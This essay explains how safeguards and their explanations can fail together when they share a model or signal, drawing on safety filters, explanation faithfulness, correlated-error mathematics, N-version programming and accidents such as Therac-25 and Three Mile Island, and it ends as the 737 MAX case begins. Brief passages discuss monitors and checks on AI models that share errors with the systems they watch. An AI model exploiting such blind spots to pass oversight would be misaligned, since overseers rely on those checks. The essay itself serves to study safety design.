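# When a safety mechanism and its explanation fail together

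## Safeguards, explanations and the models behind them

A safeguard is any mechanism meant to prevent harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous actions, an alarm, an interlock that keeps a machine from starting while its door is open, or a monitor that watches another system. Many safeguards that rely on computer models also come with an explanation, an account of why the safeguard allowed or stopped something. Operators and accident investigators use these explanations to decide how far to trust the safeguard. If the safeguard and its explanation draw on the same source, a single error in that source can make the decision wrong while the explanation still looks sound.

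An imaginary warehouse robot is driving towards a shelf at 2 metres per second. Its planner proposes holding that speed for one more moment, after which the shelf will be 1.5 metres away. Before the motors receive the command, a filter calculates whether the robot could then stop before the shelf. In the filter's model, the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, so the stopping distance is v²/2a = 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre. That is less than 1.5 metres, so the filter allows the command. An operator who asks why gets the answer "predicted stopping distance 1.0 m, distance to shelf 1.5 m".

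If the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only half the deceleration, the robot needs 2 metres to stop and hits the shelf. The model doesn't include water, so neither the filter's calculation nor the explanation changes.

### Filters and world models

Control engineers call the robot's filter a safety filter. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, define it as an automatic process that monitors an autonomous system while it runs and changes the intended action when that action could end in catastrophe. The filter has to predict, because a check of present position alone would pass a drone that is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. Hsu and colleagues already count that drone as unsafe. Their models include a disturbance term for whatever the designers cannot predict, such as wind or worn motors. A robust guarantee covers every disturbance within a stated bound, so it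 does not cover the wet floor if nobody considered water when setting that bound.

The predictions come from a world model, which is written by hand or learned from data and describes what follows from an action. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems carry mathematical safety guarantees, with a verifier proving that the system meets its safety specification relative to the world model. A flawless proof about the warehouse robot would therefore establish only that it stops within a metre on a floor where the brakes work as the model assumes. The paper accordingly requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety, but the guarantee still depends on the model doing so.

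One can measure how much a filter's worth depends on its model. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, built a filter for simulated robot arms that tries out candidate movements in a copy of the simulator and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations, such as shoving a bystander object more than 5 millimetres. With an exact copy, the share of episodes free of violations rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on two families of benchmark tasks. Bolla then shifted the objects in the copy at random, by a median of 3.18 millimetres, which erased 70% of the gain on one benchmark and 34% on another. Part of the loss occurred because the copy already showed some objects beyond the 5-millimetre limit, so the filter could not flag a new violation.

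In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Existing safety filters let the car drive on until it collided. Two of the filters had built-in warning signals, but neither signal reacted adequately. One measures disagreement among several predictors, which here agreed on the wrong answer. The other checks the filter's safety estimates against one another, which amounts to what Cao and Bansal call "self-consistency within the incorrect model". They were able to expose the error by comparing the state the model had predicted with the state inferred from the latest camera image. The gap between the two rose sharply as the car entered the zone.

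### What an explanation is about

An explanation of an AI system shows why or how the system produced a specific output from a specific input (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). It may be a display, a decision tree, a list of influential features, a heat map over an image, or a text. In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, Temel (2026) simulated a warehouse robot that logs its reasons. When a worker appeared close by, the robot stopped and logged "Pedestrian detected at 1.5m with collision risk 0.70." It also logged that it would have carried on at a risk below 0.2.

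Temel scored these logs at 98 to 99%. The scores measure whether each factor has a documented link to a sensor reading, whether the record has gaps, and whether it contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale. They don't measure whether the risk really was 0.70, so a complete log can still be wrong.

Researchers most often ask that an explanation be faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what the model computes, whether or not the model is right about the world. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, warns that a fluent and persuasive explanation may still miss the computations that influenced the output. Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. One criterion is whether the model's internal computation runs through whatever the explanation names, and another is whether removing it lowers the model's score.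 But the criteria reconstructed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) all concern only whether the explanation's claim about the model is correct.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation is faithful by checking whether people who have seen it are better at guessing the model's output for similar inputs. The warehouse robot's explanation does very well on this test. Anyone who has read it can predict that the filter would also allow the action with the shelf 1.2 metres away and would block it at 0.9 metres. Both predictions are correct whether the floor is wet or dry.

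### The world, the model and the explanation

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, give this situation a compact notation. Let f stand for the world, that is, the true relation between circumstances and outcomes. A model h approximates f. An explanation method E takes the model and produces an explanation g. Dropping a few of their symbols, the chain is

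f ← h ← g, with g = E(h),

where each arrow points at the thing being approximated. Two separate comparisons hang on this chain. Reliability compares the predictions of h with what actually happens. Faithfulness compares g with h.

If h stays fixed and f changes because the floor goes from dry to wet, the model is the same, so E(h) and any score that compares the explanation with the model are also the same. Only reliability has changed, since the model gives 1 metre and the robot takes 2. Even a perfect faithfulness score therefore cannot distinguish the two floors. Improving E does not help either. Engineers could replace the one-line answer with a trace of every multiplication in the filter, but they would only learn more about the filter. Oh and Jin make the same point about neural networks, arguing that we learn more from an account of a network's circuits than from a list of features,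 but only about the network.

A fuller trace would print the assumed deceleration of 2 metres per second every second, and an operator who had noticed the puddle might see at once that the figure was wrong. This is probably the best use of such explanations, but it depends on the operator knowing about the puddle, which the trace did not report. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) offers a general theory of why explanations so often fail to improve decisions. It argues that explanations help only to the extent that a person can use them to verify the prediction, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation.

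Some tests of faithfulness seem to check an explanation against facts outside the model. An evaluator may ask, for instance, whether a heat map highlights the part of an X-ray that a radiologist has outlined. Oh and Jin argue that a match confirms the explanation only if one already assumes that the model tracks the disease. A mismatch is just as ambiguous, because the heat map may misrepresent the model, or it may correctly show that the model relies on the wrong part of the image.

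Oh and Jin write about scientists who want to learn from a model how nature works, and their main thesis is stronger than an argument about safeguards needs. They argue that even a model with perfect predictions may reach them by a mechanism unlike nature's, so a faithful account of the model would still not reveal nature's mechanism. The owner of a warehouse robot can accept an odd mechanism as long as the robot stops when it should. The chain matters for safeguards because h can be wrong about the case at hand without any sign of it in g.

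### Two faults and their combinations

A model can be right or wrong about the world, and an explanation can be faithful or unfaithful to the model. Neither settles the other, so all four combinations occur. With the robot they look like this:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Dry floor. The explanation gives the 1.0 m stopping distance that the filter computed. | Dry floor. The explanation gives "no people in the aisle", which the filter never checked. |
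| **Model wrong** | Wet floor. The explanation gives the 1.0 m stopping distance that the filter computed. | Wet floor. The explanation gives "floor grip tested", a test the filter never ran. |

Martens and colleagues give the example of an unfaithful explanation that cites "employment stability" as a reason for a credit decision, although the model doesn't use it. An engineer can catch this fault using only the model, by changing the applicant's employment record and seeing whether the score moves.

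The central problem is a faithful explanation of a wrong model, the lower left cell. No comparison between the explanation and the model reveals a fault, and the text in the cell is exactly what one would want to see on a dry floor. Oh and Jin discuss a real medical case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee had trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays, and heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that distinguish left from right on the film. The maps were faithful, since swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of equal size. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps did not distinguish the markers from real signs of disease in the lung. Telling them apart required knowledge of where the images came from and what radiologists look at.

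The lower right cell contains both faults, and it is easy to repair the wrong one. If engineers discover that the filter never tested the floor's grip and correct the explanation to say so, the robot's case moves one cell to the left. The explanation now describes the filter accurately, but the robot still hits the shelf.

### Why a faithful explanation cannot test its own model

An explanation has to depend on the safeguard's model, or it would not be about the safeguard, but this dependence also prevents it from testing the model. Even a second model would not resolve this conflict. Suppose the engineers give the robot another model with its own moisture sensor and use it to generate the explanation. On the wet floor, the output would be "stopping distance 2.0 m, distance to shelf 1.5 m". This would be extremely useful to the operator as an independent check on the filter's model, but it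 would not be the reason the filter allowed the action. A system can provide both the explanation and the check, as long as nobody mistakes one for the other.

Martens and colleagues note that even people with experience in causal analysis confuse h and f. "Why did the system deny me credit?" is a question about h, while "Why am I not credit-worthy?" is about f, and it is easy to mistake an answer to the first for an answer to the second.

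*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of the choice for Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a model's prediction among its input features. The calculation requires an assumption about the features left out. Disregarding their correlations with the known features keeps the result true to the model, while respecting those correlations makes it true to the data. Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the application. Both versions, however, divide up the model's own prediction. "True to the data" means true to how the inputs vary together, and neither version involves checking the prediction against an outcome.

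Engineers would call what happened on the wet floor a common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail from a single cause. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, restricts the term to items that one would otherwise consider independent, and notes that such failures reduce the effectiveness of redundancy. The definition fits explained safeguards, with one qualification. A faithful explanation still reports the model correctly, but it fails as additional evidence that the action was safe, which is how its readers used it, perhaps without noticing. How much evidence it adds depends on how much it shares with the safeguard.

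Designers often have good reasons to base a safeguard and its explanation on the same information. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) counts it as an advantage that its explanations need no information beyond what the safeguard already uses. This makes the explanations easier to produce and more faithful to the safeguard, but it also makes errors harder to detect. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that no single stage of such a system can validate itself against all its own blind spots.

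A safeguard and its explanation may share the sensor signal, the dynamics model that predicts motion, the labels in the training data, or the base model from which developers derived both a system and its monitor. They may also share an assumption that all the designers happened to hold, or the encoder, the part of a learned model that compresses observations into an internal "latent" state. The encoder is perhaps the least visible of these. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that an encoder can map a safe and an unsafe situation to the same latent state, and the filter then has to treat them alike. An explanation that starts from that latent state cannot distinguish them either.

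## How shared errors weaken an explanation as evidence

When an operator reads the warehouse robot's explanation, finds nothing wrong and lets the robot carry on, the operator is using the explanation as a second check. The value of that check depends on how often an explanation looks sound when the safeguard is wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, quantifies that value.

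Suppose a safeguard is right in 90% of cases, and in 95% of those its explanation looks sound to a reviewer. Let q be the share of wrong cases in which the explanation looks sound too. Once the reviewer has read a sound-looking explanation, the probability that the safeguard is right is

P(right | sound) = (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × q).

If q is 10%, an explanation that looks sound raises confidence from 90% to 98.8%. If q is 90%, it raises confidence only to 90.5%. Better writing would hardly help. Even if explanations looked sound in every right case, confidence would rise only to 90.9% with q still at 90%. A high q also makes a bad-looking explanation much less useful as a warning. It would cut confidence to 33% if q is 10%, but only to 82% if q is 90%.

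For errors like the wet floor, which leave the explanation unchanged, q is as high as the rate in the right cases, so reading the explanation does not change confidence. The explanation is more useful against errors that show in its text. If a programmer had entered a braking deceleration of 200 metres per second squared, the operator could spot the error from the predicted stopping distance of one centimetre.

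### False agreement

The same problem can be framed as estimating how often two checks will both fail, given the error rate of each. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the term "false agreement" for cases where two checks both accept something false. The paper studies language models, whose errors on the same claims are correlated, but its formula holds for any two checks with yes-or-no results.

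Consider only actions that are in fact dangerous. Let E₁ equal 1 when the safeguard wrongly accepts such an action and 0 when it does not, and let E₂ do the same for the reviewer. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both err, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. The covariance of the two errors is therefore FA − p₁p₂. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, which for yes-or-no variables are √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)), gives the error correlation ρ. Solving for FA gives

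FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1−p₁)) √(p₂(1−p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest comes from the checks' tendency to err on the same cases. FA cannot exceed min(p₁, p₂), because two checks cannot err together more often than the better one errs. Gorbett and colleagues also define coverage, C = 1 − FA/min(p₁, p₂), as the share of the better check's errors that the other check exposes by disagreeing.

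With a safeguard that misses 5% of dangerous actions and a reviewer who misses 10%, the formula gives these values:

| Error correlation ρ | False agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | about 3.8% | about 25% |
| 0.69, the highest possible at these rates | 5% | 0% |

The individual error rates are the same in every row, so a designer who knows only those rates could misjudge the pair's false-agreement rate by a factor of ten. Under the same formula, a reviewer who missed half of all dangerous actions, but independently of the safeguard, would leave a false-agreement rate of 2.5%. That is lower than the rate for the reviewer in the middle row, who misses only a tenth. Independence can't make up for every loss of accuracy, though, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that a more diverse check may add enough errors of its own to cancel the gain.

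An operator whose only knowledge of the aisle comes from the explanation will accept an action whenever the filter does. The two error rates are then equal, ρ is 1, and coverage is zero. Coverage rises only if the operator also gets information from elsewhere, such as by glancing at the floor.

We cannot work out any of these quantities from a record of how often the two checks agreed, because the record looks the same whether both were right or both were wrong. Someone has to establish separately which actions were dangerous.

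### Failures with a common cause

Reliability engineers met this problem in hardware, where the usual defence against a broken device is to install another one. The most common model of shared failures is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it for devices that fail at a constant rate λ. A fraction β of those failures comes from causes that affect every device at once, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect each device separately.

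The effect is easiest to see in a pair of shutdown devices, either of which can stop a plant. Their failures stay hidden until a technician tests them, at intervals of length τ. A single device has on average a probability of about λτ/2 of being dead when the plant needs it, since a failure can come at any point in the interval. For two devices that fail separately, the average is about (λτ)²/3. Adding the common causes gives

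PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2,

where PFD stands for the average probability of failure on demand. If λτ is 0.02, one device fails 1% of the time. Two fully independent devices would both fail 0.013% of the time. With β at 10%, the figure is 0.11%, and nine tenths of that comes from the common causes. A third or fourth device would not help much, because the term βλτ/2 stays the same however many devices there are.

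Estimates of β usually come from expert judgement or from checklists. The checklist in the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 gives between 1% and 10% for sensors, though critics find its scores somewhat arbitrary. The model also crudely assumes that a common cause always disables every device. But it comes with a useful distinction between a root cause, which does the damage, and a coupling factor, a shared property that exposes several devices to it. When the robot hits the shelf, the root cause is water, and the coupling factor is the braking model from which both the filter and its explanation take their numbers. For errors in the braking model, β is 1, because any error there that affects the filter also affects the explanation.

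Identical software behaves the same way. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems with the same hardware and software. A number grew too large for the active unit's software to handle, and the unit shut down as designed. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason.

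### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

A natural remedy for shared errors is N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from one specification without talking to each other, and a vote among the programs decides the output. Early advocates expected the programs to fail independently, so that two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would fail together once in a million.

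Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this does not follow, even if the teams share nothing but the task. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. One can think of θ as the difficulty of the input. For any given input, two teams fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

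P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the answer under independence. The variance of θ can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose two teams write programs without influencing each other. One input in ten is hard, and each program fails on 10% of the hard inputs and never on the rest, so each fails on 1% of inputs overall. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. But they fail together on 1% of the hard inputs, which is 0.1% of all inputs, or ten times as many. The first program's failure is a sign that the input is hard, which raises the chance that the second also fails from 1% to 10%.

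Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the effect with a made-up but plausible spread of input difficulties for programs that each fail twice in ten thousand runs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion runs. With the varying difficulties, it took seventeen programs to reach that level. They also found that adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs that most teams get wrong. Similarly, if 60% of reviewers would accept a certain misleading explanation, a majority of three accepts it 65% of the time, and larger panels accept it more often still.

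The result also explains why the predictors in Cao and Bansal's simulated car agreed on the wrong answer. None of them had been trained on slippery surfaces, so the slippery zone was hard for all of them.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that must work by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and

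P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the hard tenth of inputs for method A were an easy tenth for method B, and vice versa, the two programs in the example above would never fail together, which is better than independence. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) doubt that anyone could justify assuming this in a real project. But they think that which inputs are hard will always differ somewhat between two methods, so using different methods should on average work better than using one method twice, provided that both are equally reliable.

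A designer should look for a check that works well in cases that are hard for the safeguard. This is more practical advice than a general call for independence. For example, a wet floor is a hard case for any calculation that assumes a braking force, even one written carefully by a separate team. It is an easy case for a device that measures how quickly the robot is actually slowing down, although the measurement may come late.

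### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their difficulties. Evidence from real programs came in 1986, when Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported on 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All the students worked from one specification, which researchers had already cleaned up after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all the programs.

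Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 inputs would be expected to cause two or more to fail. The excess was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

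The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of the computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, tested for only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. About half of the faults they found occurred in more than one program. Common faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the programmer with the most experience of real-time systems had made several of them.

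Advocates of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students, objected to the result. They said that the students who wrote the programs had followed no proper development method, that the programs were small and poorly tested, and that a more disciplined experiment at Los Angeles had found hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The programs in their experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, against 27% in an earlier experiment by the critics. The Los Angeles group had not tested for independence and had counted identical faults in the program text, whereas a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's data, programs often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated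 and were in different parts of the code.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on this point. A separate NASA study of 20 programs, later published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan et al., 1991), also found that failures were not independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, was a member of that study's team. The complaint about scale is stronger, since Knight and Leveson's programs were at most a thousand lines long and solved a single problem. But Knight and Leveson had acknowledged this in the original paper, and the critics' own programs were not much larger.

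The experiment's data don't justify giving up on diverse software, although people have often cited it as a reason to do so. Littlewood and colleagues point out that systems of three programs with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004. Going by the published failure counts, independent failures would have brought it down to about 0.000001. The extra programs were well worth having, but they helped far less than multiplying failure rates would suggest. These rates are also averages, and some trios did worse than some single programs.

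Later work has refined this picture without overturning it. Ashmore and colleagues describe a 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website. Writing programs in different languages made their faults more diverse, but the benefit of having several versions shrank as the individual programs became more reliable. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems require. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and people have begun to experiment with many programs for one specification, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports. The lower cost removes an old objection to the method, but it does not affect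 whether the versions tend to fail on the same inputs.

### Two arguments with one assumption

Safety engineers use diversity in arguments as well as in machines. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, supported a claim about its protection software with two separate lines of reasoning, known as legs. When a safeguard, such as a filter, comes with an explanation, people can similarly argue that an action is safe both because the filter allowed it and because the reasons make sense.

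Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, asked how much a leg can contribute. Their example is the claim that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. If engineers run 4,603 realistic demands and see no failure, statistics allow them 99% confidence in the claim. That figure presupposes that the test demands resemble real ones. An engineer who is only 99% sure of this, and who cautiously treats the claim as false if the assumption fails, has

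doubt ≤ 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02.

The doubt has doubled. More testing can shrink the first term towards zero, but it can't reduce the 1% chance that the assumption behind the tests is false. A second argument that rests on a different assumption might make up for that chance. If two arguments each gave 90% confidence and were independent enough for their doubts to multiply, together they would give 99%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think real arguments will seldom be that independent.

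*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyzes a safety argument whose two legs share a weakness. One leg is testing, and it relies on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test output is correct. The other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, and it relies on the specification being right. An engineer who doubts the specification has reason to doubt the oracle too, since its builders probably used the same specification to decide which outputs are correct. Littlewood and Wright drew these dependencies as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each uncertain item depend on the items pointing to it, and calculated an expert's confidence after a test with no failures and a successful proof.

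In one reasonably plausible example, the additional leg of the argument cut the doubt to a third. But a leg can also support the claim entirely and still lower the total confidence in it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how passing a test can lower confidence in a claim. An engineer has a successful proof and is 90% sure of the specification. If the specification is right, the system fails once in 9,000 demands, which satisfies the claim. If it is wrong, there is an even chance that the claim holds, so the engineer's confidence in the claim is 95%. The engineer then runs 4,603 test demands, using an oracle based on the same specification. If the specification is right, the oracle works, and the system has a 40% chance of failing at least once. If the specification is wrong, suppose the oracle misses every failure. A run with no reported failures is then more likely with a wrong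 specification than with a right one. After such a run, the engineer's trust in the specification should fall from 90% to 84%, and confidence in the claim from 95% to 92%.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts' beliefs ever combine in this way. Even in the more ordinary case, a shared assumption limits how much an explanation can support a safeguard's decision. Suppose the filter's decision and its explanation both assume a dry floor, and there is a 5% chance that the floor is wet. On the same cautious reckoning, doubt about the decision cannot fall below 5%, however clear and detailed the explanation is.

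For the proof leg, Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest judging the tests against the original engineering requirements instead of the formal specification. Passing these tests is then evidence that the specification is right, which is an assumption of the proof. The equivalent for the robot would be to measure its braking distance on the actual floor.

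## Safety devices and displays fed by the same signal

A gauge or indicator light is about the simplest explanation a safeguard can have. It shows operators the value the machine is acting on, and they use it to decide whether to carry on. Displays on a radiation machine, in a nuclear power station and on an airliner relied on the same signal as a protective system, and in each case the people reading them misjudged a dangerous fault.

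### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons, which it either spread over the patient's tissue or converted into X-rays to reach deeper tumours. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

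X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times higher than electron treatment does, because a cone-shaped filter in the beam's path absorbs most of the output. A turntable positions the equipment for each mode, either the X-ray target and filter or the magnets that spread the electrons. If the high-current beam comes on without the filter in place, the patient receives an enormous dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits to prevent this. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left much of this protection to software. The same software placed the turntable, checked its position, released the beam and wrote the messages on the operator's console.

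In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, then corrected it to "e" for electrons within the eight seconds that the machine took to set its bending magnets. Because of a programming error, the change reached the part of the software that moved the turntable but not the part that set the beam. The machine therefore combined the beam settings for X-rays with the turntable position for electrons. The console displayed the corrected prescription, with the messages "verified" and "beam ready".

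When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again. Later simulations indicated that he may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when the prescribed dose was 180. He died five months later.

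The figure of 6 came from ion chambers, detectors in the beam's path that measure the dose. The beam was so intense that it saturated them, and they then gave far too low a reading. The machine's automatic cut-off used the same chambers. If each arrow shows where the signal goes, the arrangement was

beam cut-off ← ion chambers → dose on the console.

The cut-off failed less badly than the console display. It needed three high readings in a row, so it stopped the beam after about 0.3 seconds, which was too late but better than nothing. The console showed an underdose. An AECL technician later testified that "Malfunction 54" meant a dose either too high or too low, but the operator's manual did not explain the code. The only clue on the console to which had happened was the number 6.

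In Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, the console showed no dose for the treatment beam. The turntable was in a third position, which holds a mirror for aligning the patient. This position has no ion chamber to measure the dose because the beam should never be on there. The software was supposed to block the beam in this position, but it skipped the check whenever a certain counter was at zero. The counter rose by one with each pass through the set-up routine and could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to give the "set" command when the counter was at zero, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The turntable carried both the equipment that made the beam safe and the chambers that measured it, so one wrong position took both out of the beam's path.

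In 1983, AECL analyzed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the failures that could cause it. AECL left out any remaining programming errors, assuming that extensive testing had reduced them. The fault tree did include computer failures, but apparently only those caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances. AECL put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 10⁻¹¹ and did not justify the number.

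The same omission undermined the company's later reassurances. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switches and told hospitals that the hazard analysis showed an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the hospital's staff did not believe the machine could be responsible, and their physicist later cited AECL's figure as the reason. The hospital asked for an explanation, and AECL sent two pages of technical arguments that an overdose was impossible, but it had not considered the part of the machine that was probably at fault.

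The Therac-20's software contained the same error that fatally injured the patients in Tyler, but the machine had independent protective circuits that kept the beam from coming on when the error occurred. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on a Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began to use it. The students were triggering the error by editing the settings in unusual ways.

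In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate system to verify the turntable's position, using a potentiometer, an electrical position sensor. Canada's radiation regulator asked for such a system that November. AECL announced it only in February 1987, after the last accident, along with a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse. That circuit works without the software but still takes its signal from ion chambers, which can saturate and read too low. Saturation also affected the investigation. After a second fatal overdose in Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced the fault and measured about 804 rads before realizing that his ion chamber had saturated, and AECL later measured 25,000 rads.

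Evidence from outside the Therac-25 did reach the staff, so a shared signal does not account for everything that went wrong. Patients described burning and electric shocks. When the first victim, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, he said that was not possible. In Tyler in March 1986, however, the operator could not see or hear her patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. One operator testified that her training had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

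### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost the flow of water that normally carried its heat away. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) describes how pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose until a relief valve opened, and how the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water.

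The control room had a light for this valve. According to BTW Media, it showed that the control system had sent an electrical command to close, and did not show whether the valve had actually shut. In the notation used for the Therac-25, the arrangement was

relief valve ← close command → control-room light.

The ion chambers in Tyler sent a false signal down both branches. In this case the close command was correct, and the fault was in the valve, after the branches split, so it could not affect the light. The light correctly showed the control system's command, but the operators took it as evidence of the valve's position.

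Since the operators believed the valve was shut, they had to find another explanation for what they saw. The pressure was falling, which suggested a leak. But the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, which suggested too much water. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank, so water rose towards the opening even as the system as a whole lost water. No gauge measured the water level in the reactor vessel, and the operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the pressurizer. They therefore cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically, and part of the reactor core later melted.

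Other instruments contradicted the light. BTW Media lists a hotter-than-normal drain pipe downstream of the valve, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump filling with water, and the falling pressure. None of these readings depended on the close command. But the valve or its neighbours had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the operators were used to a hot drain pipe and did not treat it as proof of an open valve. They took about two hours and 22 minutes to stop the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

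An earlier event at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio began almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open, and the crew found and isolated the leak after about twenty minutes, much faster than the operators at Three Mile Island did. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. But Davis-Besse was running at low power, so its reactor produced much less heat and the delay did less harm.

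The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that equipment failures had contributed to the operators' failure to recognize the plant's condition, but it also called their training deficient. A light connected to the valve itself might have let the operators end the accident within minutes, and US regulators later required plants to install direct indications of whether such valves were open. But independent evidence helps only if the people who see it recognize that it contradicts the display, and the operators had such evidence and explained it away.

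### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 has a vane on each side of its nose to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier models, which changed its handling at high angles of attack. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the measured angle was too high.

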